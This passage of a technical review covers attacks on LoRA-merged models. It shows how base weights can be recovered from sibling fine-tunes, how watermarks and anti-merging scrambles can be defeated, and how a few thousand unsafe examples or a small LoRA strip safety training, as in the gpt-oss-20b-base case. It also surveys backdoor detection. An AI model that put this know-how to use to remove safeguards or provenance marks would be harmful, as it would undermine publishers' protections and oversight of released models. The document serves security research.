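DSiRe uses the strengths of an update's directions but ignores the directions themselves. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It breaks each update into rank-1 components and records each component's strength, input direction and output direction. A neural network then combines these records across all the layers into a single description of the adapter. The network can predict an adapter's properties without running the base model or using the adapter's training data, but it first has to learn from a large collection of adapters whose properties are known.

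Han and colleagues tested whether a system called W2T could identify the kinds of examples an adapter was trained on. They trained image adapters on celebrity portraits with particular facial features and on photographs of birds with particular traits, and language adapters on text expressing particular emotions. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that W2T scores an adapter with a given attribute higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. W2T scored 90% for faces, 74% for birds and 61% for emotions. The emotion result is only slightly better than guessing, so there is much less evidence that this method could reveal the subject of a language model's private training text.

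W2T did far better at predicting performance. For adapters trained with different settings on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it predicted test accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. A competitor with a vendor's updates might therefore be able to rank them by quality without running them. But all these adapters had learned the same task, and W2T had been trained on the scores of many similar ones.

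The researchers also tried to find adapters for a given task in a mixed collection, using a network trained only on ARC-Easy. Its ranking score out of 100 was 99 for harder science questions, 88 for programming, 51 for yes-or-no questions and 25 for mathematics. For mathematics, comparing the raw weights scored higher, at 33.

Han and colleagues list merged adapters among the cases their system, W2T, does not yet handle. Subtracting the base should make these adapters usable, because W2T's components depend only on the product BA. The researchers normally calculate the components from the two factors, which is faster, but found that decomposing the full product gives almost identical results. Decomposing the product took 73 milliseconds per matrix instead of 0.8, a difference that would hardly matter to an attacker.

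The attacker would still need a labelled collection of adapters to train the network. They could build one with the recovered base, or perhaps with a closely related public model. W2T, trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, had an AUROC of 89.2% for faces when tested on adapters for version 1.5, compared with 89.3% for a network trained on version 1.5 adapters.

Together, DSiRe and W2T reveal the size of the training set, some broad attributes and a measure of quality. This information could be commercially sensitive, but neither method reconstructs the training examples, so they expose much less than a copy of the customer's data would.

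### Probing a model with new updates

Someone who has a model's weights can also train new LoRAs on it to investigate what it has learned. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses this to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen signal sets off. For example, an attacker might add a small patch to some of the training pictures and label those pictures "aeroplane". The trained model then works normally on ordinary pictures but identifies anything with the patch as an aeroplane.

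The method trains a small LoRA towards each possible answer and measures how the weights change. If the model already has a shortcut to "aeroplane", training it towards that answer should require only a small change, in a direction similar to the existing weights. Two quantities capture this:

E = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

C = ⟨W, ΔW⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖ΔW‖)

Here ΔW is the new update, E is its relative size, and C is the cosine of the angle between it and the existing weights. Arazzi and Nocera put E and C on a common scale across the possible answers, subtract E from C, and suspect the answer with the highest result.

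When 20% of the training images contained the trigger, the method ranked the right answer first for 86.7% of the models and in the top three for 94.3%, compared with 80.0% and 91.1% for the best competing method. Rare triggers were much harder to find. On one set of images, the full procedure, which can name several candidates, included the right answer 96% of the time when 20% of the images contained the trigger, but only 42% of the time when 1% did. All the models were small image classifiers, so these results are weak evidence about language models or image generators.

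The user needs the model's weights and a small sample of clean images, but not the original training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The user can train the new LoRAs on a merged model directly, so checking it does not require a recovered base. However, a recovered base could help trace a backdoor, because one that the method found in a customer's model but not in the base would probably have come from the customer's fine-tuning. The researchers did not try this comparison.

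Arazzi and Nocera also tested whether the method could perform membership inference, which means determining whether particular examples were in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it ranked batches of training images above other images with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. Checking how confidently and correctly the model labelled the images worked better, at 0.97 to 1.00. A further experiment found no consistent difference between training images and new images of the same class. The method seems to detect whether the model was trained on similar content, and they do not present it as a way to identify individual training examples.

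### Watermarked copies

A publisher can put a different hidden mark in each customer's copy of a model, so that it can trace a leaked copy, or a picture made with it, to one customer. If the publisher adds each mark with LoRA and merges it into the weights, the copies are all fine-tunes of the same base model.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, designed a watermark of this kind for customised versions of Stable Diffusion. Every picture from a marked model contains a hidden 48-bit message, which the publisher can read with a separate decoder. The update has the form

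Mᵢ = A Sᵢ B

The matrices A and B are the same for every customer, and only the diagonal matrix Sᵢ between them depends on the customer's message, so the publisher can make a new copy without further training. (A comes first here, the reverse of the usual LoRA order.) The decoder read about 96% of the bits correctly from pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about 95% on average for 25 customised versions.

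Customers can damage the mark by averaging the weights of their copies. Feng and colleagues averaged two copies and found that the bits on which the messages agreed survived, while the others became random. This happens because each bit set to 1 adds a fixed pattern to Sᵢ. The average contains the full pattern where both messages have a 1 and none of it where both have a 0. Where they differ, it contains the pattern at half strength, and the decoder is about equally likely to read a 0 or a 1.

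Two random 48-bit messages agree on about 24 bits. After averaging, the decoder should read those 24 correctly and guess about half of the rest correctly, so the decoded message should match each customer's on about 36 of the 48 bits, or 75%. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured a match of 71% for AquaLoRA and about 75% for four other designs. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a test for a particular colluder's mark then succeeded only 41% to 53% of the time.

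### Would weight recovery remove the watermark?

Recovering the unmarked original would remove the watermark completely, whereas averaging only damages it. Spectral DeTuning probably could not recover the original from AquaLoRA copies, because every customer's update has the form ASᵢB, with the same A and B. If an attacker proposed W + ADB as the base instead of the true W, where D is any r × r matrix, the updates would become A(Sᵢ − D)B. These still have rank at most r, so the attacker could not rule out the wrong base, however many copies they had.

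If the attacker set the rank to AquaLoRA's default of 320, the basic version of Spectral DeTuning would not improve on its starting point, an ordinary average. This follows from the published formula, but no published experiment appears to have applied weight recovery to AquaLoRA.

A publisher who trained a separate watermark LoRA for each customer would have less protection. If those updates pointed in largely different directions, the copies would meet the conditions for recovery, and the attacker could compute the unmarked model. Reusing A and B makes AquaLoRA convenient and may also make it resistant to this attack, which Feng and colleagues did not set out to prevent.

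### Making averaged copies useless

Fei and colleagues accept that averaging will damage the mark and instead try to make the averaged model useless. They put the mark in the decoder, the part of an image generator that produces the final picture, by adding a small module whose settings depend on the customer's message. They also change the module's weights differently for each customer, with changes that cancel out when that customer's model runs.

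For example, one customer's copy could multiply a number by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by −1 and then by −6, so both multiply it by 6 in total. Averaging the copies gives 0.5 for the first step and −1.5 for the second, which multiplies the number by −0.75. The real design changes the sizes and signs of weights in a similar way and also rearranges the module's 128 channels.

The table gives results for averaging two copies. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real photographs, and lower is better.

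| Design | FID of one copy | FID after averaging | Match with each colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AquaLoRA | 24.9 | 27.8 | 71% |
| Fei and colleagues, without the cancelling changes | 24.0 | 23.6 | 75% |
| Fei and colleagues, with the cancelling changes | 24.0 | 79.5 | 76% |

The cancelling changes ruined the pictures, although they did not preserve the mark. Averaging more copies did not restore their quality, and neither did three other ways of combining two copies, such as picking each weight at random from one of the two.

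Colluders could avoid this by undoing the changes before they average. Fei and colleagues argue that this is impractical because there are 128! × 2²⁵⁶ possible arrangements and signs, too many to try. But that assumes colluders would guess blindly. According to their equations, the design multiplies all the weights in a filter by the same number and moves the filter to a new position, so corresponding filters in two copies are still multiples of each other. Colluders could match the filters by comparing all 128 × 128 pairs, rescale them, and then average the copies as before. This attack is a deduction from the equations, and the paper does not report testing it.

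Apparently no test of this design has included weight recovery either, and Spectral DeTuning is poorly suited to it. The cancelling changes can alter a matrix in every direction, so the differences between copies do not have low rank. Outside the decoder, all the copies are identical, so there is nothing to recover.

### Fingerprints in language models

A publisher can fine-tune a language model to give a particular, unusual answer to each of many secret prompts, then identify the model later just by querying it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 such prompt-answer pairs to Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of general ability. A publisher could give each customer's copy different pairs, and Nasery and colleagues argue that having many pairs helps to catch customers who combine their copies.

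Their training method does not restrict the change to a low rank, so Spectral DeTuning would not normally apply. But if a publisher used a separate LoRA to add each customer's pairs, the copies would be siblings. Recovering the base would then remove every pair unique to one customer, provided the updates were different enough. Pairs already trained into the base would survive, because all the copies share them, but they would identify only the publisher, not the customer who leaked the model.

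## Can a publisher prevent the recovery?

A publisher can prevent weight recovery by keeping merged weights private, or by training siblings that differ from one another in more than a few directions. Both give up some of LoRA's convenience. Less demanding defences seem possible in theory, but the case for them is mostly algebraic, and some of them fail even in the algebra.

In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence but hoped that one would be found. They suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an infeasible number of siblings. They also noted that nobody can retract a public model after someone finds a weakness in it, so a defence has to be in place before release. *LoREnc*, a protection scheme proposed in 2026, uses Spectral DeTuning as a test. The other published methods below were developed for different problems, such as stopping people from combining models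 without permission, so their effect on weight recovery has to be inferred.

### Releasing less

The simplest precaution is to release no more than two merged models from any one base, since three are generally enough to determine the base. Releasing only one is safer, because two leave little undetermined, and an attacker who knows something else about the base may be able to work out the rest. The limit has to cover every model the publisher ever makes from that base, including later updates and privately delivered models that might leak.

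Even a single release exposes the matrices that fine-tuning did not change, which in the Mistral tests held about 80% of the weights. Fine-tuning different layers for each customer is therefore a poor way to confuse attackers, because if one customer's LoRA skips a matrix, that customer's file contains the original.

Hosting the models avoids the problem, but the publisher then has to pay for the computing and loses customers who can't send their data to someone else's server.

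A publisher that mainly wants to hide a raw model can do so with less compute by training it for safety once, before making any of the public fine-tuned versions. This takes at most one extra training run, but an attacker could still recover the safety-trained model.

### Raising the rank

Full fine-tuning avoids the low-rank differences that the attack relies on. The download stays the same size, because merged models are already full-size files, but training needs more memory. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, stores two extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, which comes to about 56 GB for seven billion weights at 32-bit precision.

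For many publishers, the extra money spent on full fine-tuning may buy little beyond keeping the base model secret. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA has enough capacity for the amounts of data typically used after pre-training, though it does worse on very large datasets. Even with enough capacity, LoRA may learn less efficiently than full fine-tuning.

LoRA with a higher rank looks like a compromise. To see how much it helps, take a proposed base W* for a d × k matrix. Requiring W′ᵢ − W* to have rank at most r imposes (d − r)(k − r) conditions on W*, which has dk unknown entries. The attacker therefore needs roughly

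n ≥ dk / ((d − r)(k − r))

siblings, and never fewer than three. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix this gives:

| Rank of the updates | Values LoRA trains, compared with full fine-tuning | Fewest siblings that could determine the base |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3% | 3 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 3 |
| 2,048 | 100% | 4 |
| 3,072 | 150% | 16 |
| 3,840 | 188% | 256 |

Three siblings in general position are enough for recovery at ranks up to 1,365. By the time a fourth is needed, LoRA is training as many values as full fine-tuning would. A publisher could therefore in principle force an attacker to collect an infeasible number of siblings, but not by raising the rank while keeping LoRA more efficient than full fine-tuning.

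A much lower rank might still defeat the present algorithm, as rank 32 did for ViT but not for Stable Diffusion. Because the publisher has the base model, it can test this before each release by running Spectral DeTuning on the new model together with all the earlier ones and measuring the error. The release is unsafe if the attack works, and even if it fails, someone might improve the algorithm while the files are still in circulation.

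### Sharing one factor

The proof that three sibling models determine the base model assumes that their updates point in independent directions. A publisher can deliberately violate that assumption while still using low-rank LoRA.

Suppose it draws the factor A at random once, freezes it, and trains only a new B for each sibling. Then for any d × r matrix X,

W′ᵢ = W + BᵢA

  = W + XA + BᵢA − XA

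  = (W + XA) + (Bᵢ − X)A

The last line describes a different base, W + XA, with a different update for each sibling. Each update still has rank at most r, so the false base fits as well as the true one. Adding siblings does not help the attacker, because the same X works for all of them.

The earlier 3 × 3 example in which every model changed only the first row works the same way, except that the models share B instead of A.

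The false base and the true one agree on every input x for which Ax = 0. With a 4096 × 4096 matrix and rank 64, the attacker can therefore work out what the base does to 4,032 of the 4,096 input dimensions. The other 64, which are exactly the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model, stay hidden. This leaves 262,144 values undetermined. A design like AquaLoRA, which shares both outer factors, would hide only 4,096 values at this rank.

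As with AquaLoRA, Spectral DeTuning at rank 64 would get no closer to the base than the average of the siblings, so any safety training they share would largely remain. The attacker could tell that something was wrong, but that alone would not let them recover the base. Differences between siblings would have rank 64, so the rank-estimation method would estimate each update's rank as 32, and with three or more siblings there would usually be no base that fits at that rank.

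Using the same A protects the base model only if the publisher does so permanently and has not already released two siblings that each have their own A. One such sibling reduces the hidden part to 4,096 values, assuming independent directions. Two of them, together with any one of the protected models, are three models in general position, which is enough to recover everything.

The defence also protects the base's behaviour better than its commercial value. A competitor would still recover most of each matrix exactly, and could fill in the hidden directions from any sibling to get a working model. Freezing A also halves the number of values LoRA trains on a square matrix, which might make the customised models worse. All of this is deduced from the algebra, so a publisher would need to test both the secrecy and the quality on real models before relying on the defence.

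### Scrambling the weights

Many of a neural network's weights can be rearranged without changing what the network does. Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, used this to stop "free-riders" from downloading a fine-tuned model and combining it with one of their own. Their method, PaRaMS, changes two kinds of layer.

The first is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in which one matrix produces a list of intermediate values and a second matrix mixes them. PaRaMS shuffles the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second to match. If P is the shuffle matrix, W₁ becomes PW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Pᵀ. The intermediate values come out in a different order, but the output is the same. PaRaMS chooses the order that moves the weights as far as possible from the public pre-trained model.

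In the attention layers, PaRaMS multiplies each channel of the query matrix by a random number and divides the matching channel of the key matrix by the same number. The layer uses only the product of the two matrices, so the factors cancel. It treats the value and output matrices in the same way.

Combining a scrambled model with an ordinary one averages weights that no longer correspond, and the result is mostly useless. Spectral DeTuning depends on the same correspondence. If D₁ and D₂ are the diagonal matrices that scale the query channels of two siblings, their difference is

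D₁(W + M₁) − D₂(W + M₂) = (D₁ − D₂)W + D₁M₁ − D₂M₂

W no longer cancels, and the first term normally has full rank unless some channels happen to have the same scale in both models. An attacker who checks the rank would wrongly take this as a sign that the models came from different bases. Scrambling takes almost no computing and doesn't reduce quality, but the publisher must scramble each sibling differently, because if D₁ and D₂ are equal, the first term disappears and the difference has low rank again.

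Scrambling does little to protect layers that LoRA did not modify. A shuffled MLP computes exactly what the original did, so an attacker can copy it from any sibling model and use it unchanged.

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to the free-rider problem. Its method, MergeGuard, slightly changes what the model computes. It first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads the learned task across many smaller ones. It then subtracts a fraction of the fine-tuning change from selected weights, leaving out the layers that matter most for accuracy. In the paper's tests, a combined model's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 86.78% to 12.19%, and Gemma 2's score on school mathematics fell from 69.6% to 1.52%. The protected models lost less than 1.5%.

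Chen and colleagues exclude LoRA from the threats they consider, and MergeGuard trains all the weights, which by itself would prevent Spectral DeTuning from recovering the base model. Applying only the subtraction step to a LoRA update would give much less protection. For example, a 3 × 3 update in which every entry is 1 has rank 1. Reducing its diagonal entries to 0.9 raises the rank to 3, but the singular values are then 2.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is still very nearly rank 1. An attacker who treats it as rank 1 will recover the base with only a small error. A defence therefore needs updates with many large singular values, which full rank alone does not ensure.

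### Undoing the scramble

In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed how to reverse this kind of protection when the base is public. They noticed that fine-tuning changes are usually a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the base weights, so a scrambled fine-tuned model is almost the same as a scrambled copy of the base. Comparing it with the real base reveals the scramble.

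For attention layers, their attack looks for the matrix T that brings the protected weights Wᵖ as close as possible to the public base W:

minimise ‖WᵖT − W‖²

An exact formula gives T. The fit works because T has only 16,384 entries, while a 4096 × 128 block supplies 524,288 equations, so T can undo the scramble but cannot also erase most of the fine-tuning. For MLP layers, the attack compares every row of the protected matrix with every row of the base and finds the best one-to-one matching.

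The table shows results for an image classifier on eight tasks. In each case Guo and colleagues protected one model, combined it with unprotected ones, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. Without protection, the average accuracy was 67.2%.

| Defence | Accuracy after combining | Accuracy if the attack comes first |
|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
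| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning | 4.6% | 27.4% |

MergeLock multiplies attention weights by secret invertible matrices. MergeBarrier also replaces the MLP's internal function with an approximation. The attack cannot reverse this replacement, so Guo and colleagues used the public base's MLP layers instead. Using PaRaMS and MergeLock together gave no extra protection. On Qwen2-7B, a language model, PaRaMS reduced the average score from 49.1 to 3.1, and the attack restored it to 48.9.

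They also prove that the error in the recovered attention weights cannot exceed the size of the fine-tuning change. The public base, with no fine-tuning, also meets this bound, so the measured accuracies are better evidence than the bound.

The last row of the table is the paper's own proposed defence. It pushes the attention weights away from the base during fine-tuning until the distance is at least 5% of the base's size, then scrambles them. The model's accuracy falls only slightly, from 88.8% to 88.1%. The published formula has "min" where the description calls for "max", so anyone implementing it should check the sign of the penalty. The defence would be a risky way to hide a base fine-tuned with LoRA, because a larger low-rank update is easier to distinguish from rounding error.

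### Can siblings replace the public base?

A publisher that withholds its base model also withholds the reference this attack needs, but the sibling models may be good enough references for each other, since each is the same base with a small change.

An attacker could align the other siblings to the first. Matching shuffled rows should be easy, because only corresponding rows are nearly identical. Channel scales are slightly harder to recover. Estimating each one from a row of 4,096 weights would leave an error of about one fiftieth of the typical LoRA change, assuming that the updates are unrelated to the base's rows. After this alignment, the difference between two siblings would again be close to low-rank. The attacker could then run Spectral DeTuning, subtract the estimated updates, and use the cleaner matrices to improve the scale estimates.

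MergeLock's general matrices would be harder to remove, because the attacker would have to fit 128 unknowns for each column instead of one. This would leave an initial error of about a quarter of the typical change, so the attacker would depend much more on the later corrections.

If this worked, the attacker would recover the base model in the first sibling's scrambled arrangement. It would not match the original weight for weight, but it would compute the same outputs, which is what most attackers would want. The proposed method has not been demonstrated, but Guo and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat a secret rearrangement as lasting protection.

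### Rounding to 16 bits

The published tests used 32-bit numbers, the format in which *LoWRA Bench* stores its weights. Horwitz and colleagues trained the Mistral siblings in the 16-bit format bfloat16 but did not test the attack on merged files rounded to that format.

In bfloat16, the gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size, and a typical rounding error is that gap divided by √12. The typical change in a Mistral DPO sibling was 0.000011.

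| Size of the weight | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Typical rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000022 |
| 0.003 | 0.000015 | 0.0000044 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000018 |

The DPO update should still stand out after rounding, even though the rounding error for a weight near 0.01 is larger than the change from DPO. The attack uses many weights together, and a rank-64 update is concentrated in 64 directions, while random rounding errors spread over all 4,096. If the update's components are equally strong, each has a singular value of about 512 times the typical change, or 0.0057. The largest singular value of random rounding errors is about 128 times the typical error, which is 0.0023 even if every weight is near 0.01. Real updates also have weaker components, which rounding could hide.

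The attacker would recover the base less exactly than in the published tests. Averaging over eight siblings would reduce independent rounding errors by a factor of nearly three, to about 0.000006 for weights near 0.01. This is far worse than the DPO result of 9 × 10⁻¹² but smaller than the typical DPO change.

Rounding may even help the attacker if the publisher's base was already in bfloat16. When the merged file is rounded, a weight returns to its original value if it changed by less than half the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, which is 0.00003 for a weight near 0.01. If the changes are as small as those in the DPO siblings, about 99% of weights near 0.01 would return to their original values, and the attacker could find them by taking the value that most siblings share. For smaller weights, the attacker could run Spectral DeTuning and round its answer to the nearest bfloat16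 number, which removes any remaining error of less than half a gap. These estimates assume well-behaved updates and need testing, but they give a publisher no reason to rely on a 16-bit format.

Adding random noise before release has a similar weakness. If each sibling model gets independent noise, the noise partly averages out during recovery, while noise shared by all the siblings stays in the recovered base. Noise strong enough to spoil that base would probably spoil the released models first.

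### Four-bit files

Stronger compression changes the problem. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 4-bit formats in which each weight is a code multiplied by a scale. The code is one of a few fixed values, such as 0.5, 3 or −6, and each block of 16 or 32 neighbouring weights shares one scale. The codes take up about 90% of the file.

Li and colleagues wanted to merge LoRA updates into 4-bit models without losing accuracy, and their base models were public. But their results show how much of the base would remain visible in its merged versions.

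The obvious way to merge a LoRA update into a 4-bit base is to expand the base, add the update and compress the sum again. This can undo most of the fine-tuning. On a test of sorting bank customers' questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.2% before fine-tuning and 93.0% after it, but only 55.6% once Li and colleagues had merged the update this way. Most of the changes were too small to move a weight to another 4-bit value. In 99.4% of the 140,000 blocks they examined, the original block was still the closest fit to the updated one. A publisher who did this with a secret 4-bit base would release a model very close to that base.

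The loss isn't universal. Two larger models in another 4-bit format lost at most 3.6 percentage points, and a compression method that adjusts for its own errors kept 94% of the gain on the Llama test. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the software rounds numbers.

A second method simulates the compression during training so that the fine-tuning survives it. The merged files then differed from the base in 7.4% to 8.0% of their code bytes. An attacker with several siblings could estimate the base by taking the most common byte at each position. If three siblings each changed 8% of the bytes independently, at least two would have changed the same byte at only about 1.8% of positions. Real changes probably cluster on weights that were already close to a rounding boundary, which would make this estimate less reliable.

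Li and colleagues' method, Scale-QLoRA, trains only the scales and leaves every code unchanged. In four customised versions of Llama, all 224 sets of codes were identical to the base's. Anyone who also has the exact change to the scales can subtract it to restore the original file byte for byte, as Li and colleagues confirmed. They present this ability as a convenience for operators who want to undo a merge.

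An attacker would have the codes from a single file but would still need the original scales. The update to the scales has low rank before rounding, so Spectral DeTuning might recover them. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix in blocks of 16, the scales form a 4096 × 256 matrix, which would fit three independent updates at the rank of 58 that Li and colleagues used for Llama. But the format stores each scale in a single byte, and such coarse rounding could hide much of the low-rank structure. Looking for the most common value of each scale across the siblings might work better.

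A publisher could instead keep a 16-bit base private and release only 4-bit siblings, which removes some information about the weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.01, for example, neighbouring 4-bit values are at least 0.0008 apart. Most weights round the same way in every sibling, so comparing siblings cannot reliably restore the lost precision. However, this also means that the most common code at each position would give an attacker a fair 4-bit approximation of the base. Language models are commonly run at 4 bits, so that approximation could well be usable even though the exact weights stay hidden.

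## Can a fine-tuning change ever be treated as irreversible?

A publisher that releases only one merged model is safe from Spectral DeTuning, but someone can still undo much of the fine-tuning by training that model further. Whether the change counts as irreversible depends on what the publisher wants to prevent. It could be claiming that:

1. nobody can compute the base model's weights;
2. nobody can make the released model behave like the base again; or
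3. the model no longer contains some knowledge that the publisher tried to remove.

An attacker who has enough suitable models fine-tuned from the same base can recover the original weights, so the change to the weights is not irreversible in that case. Claims that a change in behaviour or knowledge is irreversible can fail with a single model. One can also fail without the other, because a model might refuse to explain something it knows or agree to explain something it knows nothing about.

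A test of whether fine-tuning has removed knowledge needs a comparison, because anyone with the weights can teach a model new facts. If the knowledge has gone, restoring it should take as much work as teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why safety training wears off so easily. They call language models "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training.

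They treat training as compression. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a standard coding method can store a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it, so training a model to predict is equivalent to training it to compress.

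Now suppose one model has to compress three datasets together. The probabilities that suit the combined data are an average of those that suit each dataset, weighted by size:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Let D₁ be the pre-training text, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment examples, and D₃ an even smaller set for later fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues derive a theorem that as D₃ grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its compression of the pre-training text, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|. If the pre-training text is 100,000 times larger than the alignment data, later fine-tuning disturbs the alignment roughly 100,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. (Their printed formula for the compression measure has the opposite sign from its description,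 but this does not affect the ratio.)

The theorem gives a reason to expect elasticity but does not prove that real models have it. It assumes a particular statistical distribution of replies in each dataset, and it describes a model that fits all three datasets at once. But developers train on them one after another, and the most recent examples may have more influence than their share of the data would suggest.

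In one experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier state than forwards to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained the earlier copies on text from the later ones, and the later copies on text from the earlier ones. Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely. In one comparison, for Llama 3 8B on general instructions, the loss was 0.227 backwards and 0.323 forwards. In another, for Llama 2 7B on a truthfulness dataset, it was 0.1719 backwards and 0.1721 forwards. This is fairly weak evidence, because the two directions used different text, and the text from the earlier copies may have been easier to predict.

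In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested the pull towards pre-trained behaviour more directly. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, as expected if the models were nearing their pre-trained behaviour. Training on positive and then negative film reviews gave the same pattern.

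The effect was stronger in the larger Qwen models (of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on more text. A publisher therefore can't assume that adding safety examples will make the safety training last longer.

### What further training leaves behind

Later work supports part of this account but complicates the rest. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the effect works in both directions. After they fine-tuned models to misbehave, a few steps of training on harmless replies removed most of the misbehaviour.

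In their theory, the strength of the pull depends on how varied the model's answers are. Let s be the probability that the model gives a safe answer. Among safe answers, let aᵢ be the probability that the next token is i, and let bᵢ be the same probability among unsafe answers. In the simplest version, where safe and unsafe answers continue with different tokens, the pull is

−s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ²

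A negative value means a pull away from safety. Each sum of squares is close to 1 if nearly all answers continue the same way, and close to 0 if they vary a lot. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are varied, with a sum of 0.1. If almost every safe answer begins with the same apology, their sum might be 0.8, and the pull is −0.71. If the safe answers are as varied as the unsafe ones, the pull is only −0.08. The new training examples contribute a separate term, which can add to this pull or work against it.

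To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a fixed template to a wide mixture of styles. Models trained on more repetitive replies lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers could not measure the formula's terms in a large model, so they describe these results as consistent with the theory. Varied safety examples seem to slow the reversal but not prevent it.

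They also found that a model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old state. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until each model's score was close to the original's, and then repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the model relearned. This difference could not be seen from the scores alone, and elasticity does not explain it, because all the models seemed to have returned to their starting point. Someone who restores a base model's behaviour by fine-tuning may therefore have a model that responds differently from the real base to further training.

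Ordinary customisation can produce some of the same drift. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 examples from a harmless instruction dataset. In one run, they chose examples with large gradients, which call for the biggest changes to the weights. Harmful prompts then succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 18.4% of the time, up from 2.1% before fine-tuning. The figure was 5.8% with moderate-gradient examples.

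The large-gradient examples also brought the model's output closer to that of its pre-trained version, as elasticity predicts. But Bach and colleagues found only a modest relationship between the gradients and the direction from the aligned weights back to the pre-trained ones, and only in parts of the final layer. So the model's behaviour can move towards the base model's even when most of its weights do not.

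### The case of gpt-oss-20b-base

Jack Morris made his altered version of gpt-oss-20b from a single aligned model, which OpenAI had released in August 2025 after training it to reason step by step and refuse some requests. VentureBeat reported that Morris first tried to bring out the model's pre-alignment behaviour with prompts, without success. He then reasoned that if most of the pre-trained knowledge was still in the weights, a small low-rank update might be enough to make the model write like a base model again.

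Morris trained a rank-16 LoRA on the multilayer perceptrons in just three layers. It had 60,162,048 trainable values, or 0.3% of the total, according to the model's Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*. He trained it on about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, for 1,500 steps, which took four days on eight H200 data-centre GPUs. He then merged the update into the weights.

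The resulting model continues a prompt instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", it produced more quiz questions. It will also give instructions that OpenAI's version would refuse, such as how to build a weapon.

Some critics objected that this was only a new fine-tune, which is true of the weights, as Morris accepts. The weights outside the three layers are still the ones OpenAI released, so they include any changes from OpenAI's later training. Collecting other people's versions of gpt-oss-20b would not recover the weights from before that training either, because those versions all derive from the public model.

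The evidence that the model's old behaviour has returned is mixed. The model writes free text and has lost many of its refusals, but it can still reason through problems when the user supplies the original chat format. Training on web pages would push almost any language model towards writing like a web page, so fluent free text does not show that the old behaviour has returned. Without a copy of the base model, Morris could not measure how closely the probabilities matched.

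The objection is weakest on knowledge. After a small LoRA update trained on 20,000 web documents, the model reproduced passages from three of the six books tested. The update is unlikely to have taught it those passages, so they had probably survived OpenAI's later training. However, the test was short and informal, and VentureBeat does not report whether the original gpt-oss-20b could reproduce the same passages from the same prompts. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of this knowledge the LoRA made accessible.

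The table compares this case with the recovery of Mistral-7B by Horwitz and colleagues.

| | Weight recovery: Mistral-7B | Behavioural reversal: gpt-oss-20b-base |
|---|---|---|
| Published models needed | At least 3 in theory; 8 or 12 in the tests | 1 |
| Training data | None | About 20,000 web documents |
| Compute | Under 5 minutes on a cluster, or an estimated 11 hours on one desktop GPU | 4 days on 8 data-centre GPUs |
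| Exactness | Typical weight within 0.00000001 of the original | Unknown, with no original to compare |
| What the user regains | The common ancestor's weights, and with them its behaviour and knowledge | Free-text writing, some answers the model used to refuse, and perhaps some memorised text |

Reversing fine-tuned behaviour can take much less training data than in Morris's case. Ji and colleagues removed much of a model's safety training with at most 2,000 examples.

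### Bringing back private text

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the gpt-oss case lacks. The researchers taught six small language models the email addresses of people in the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails. They then trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses, and tried to recover 100 of the addresses.

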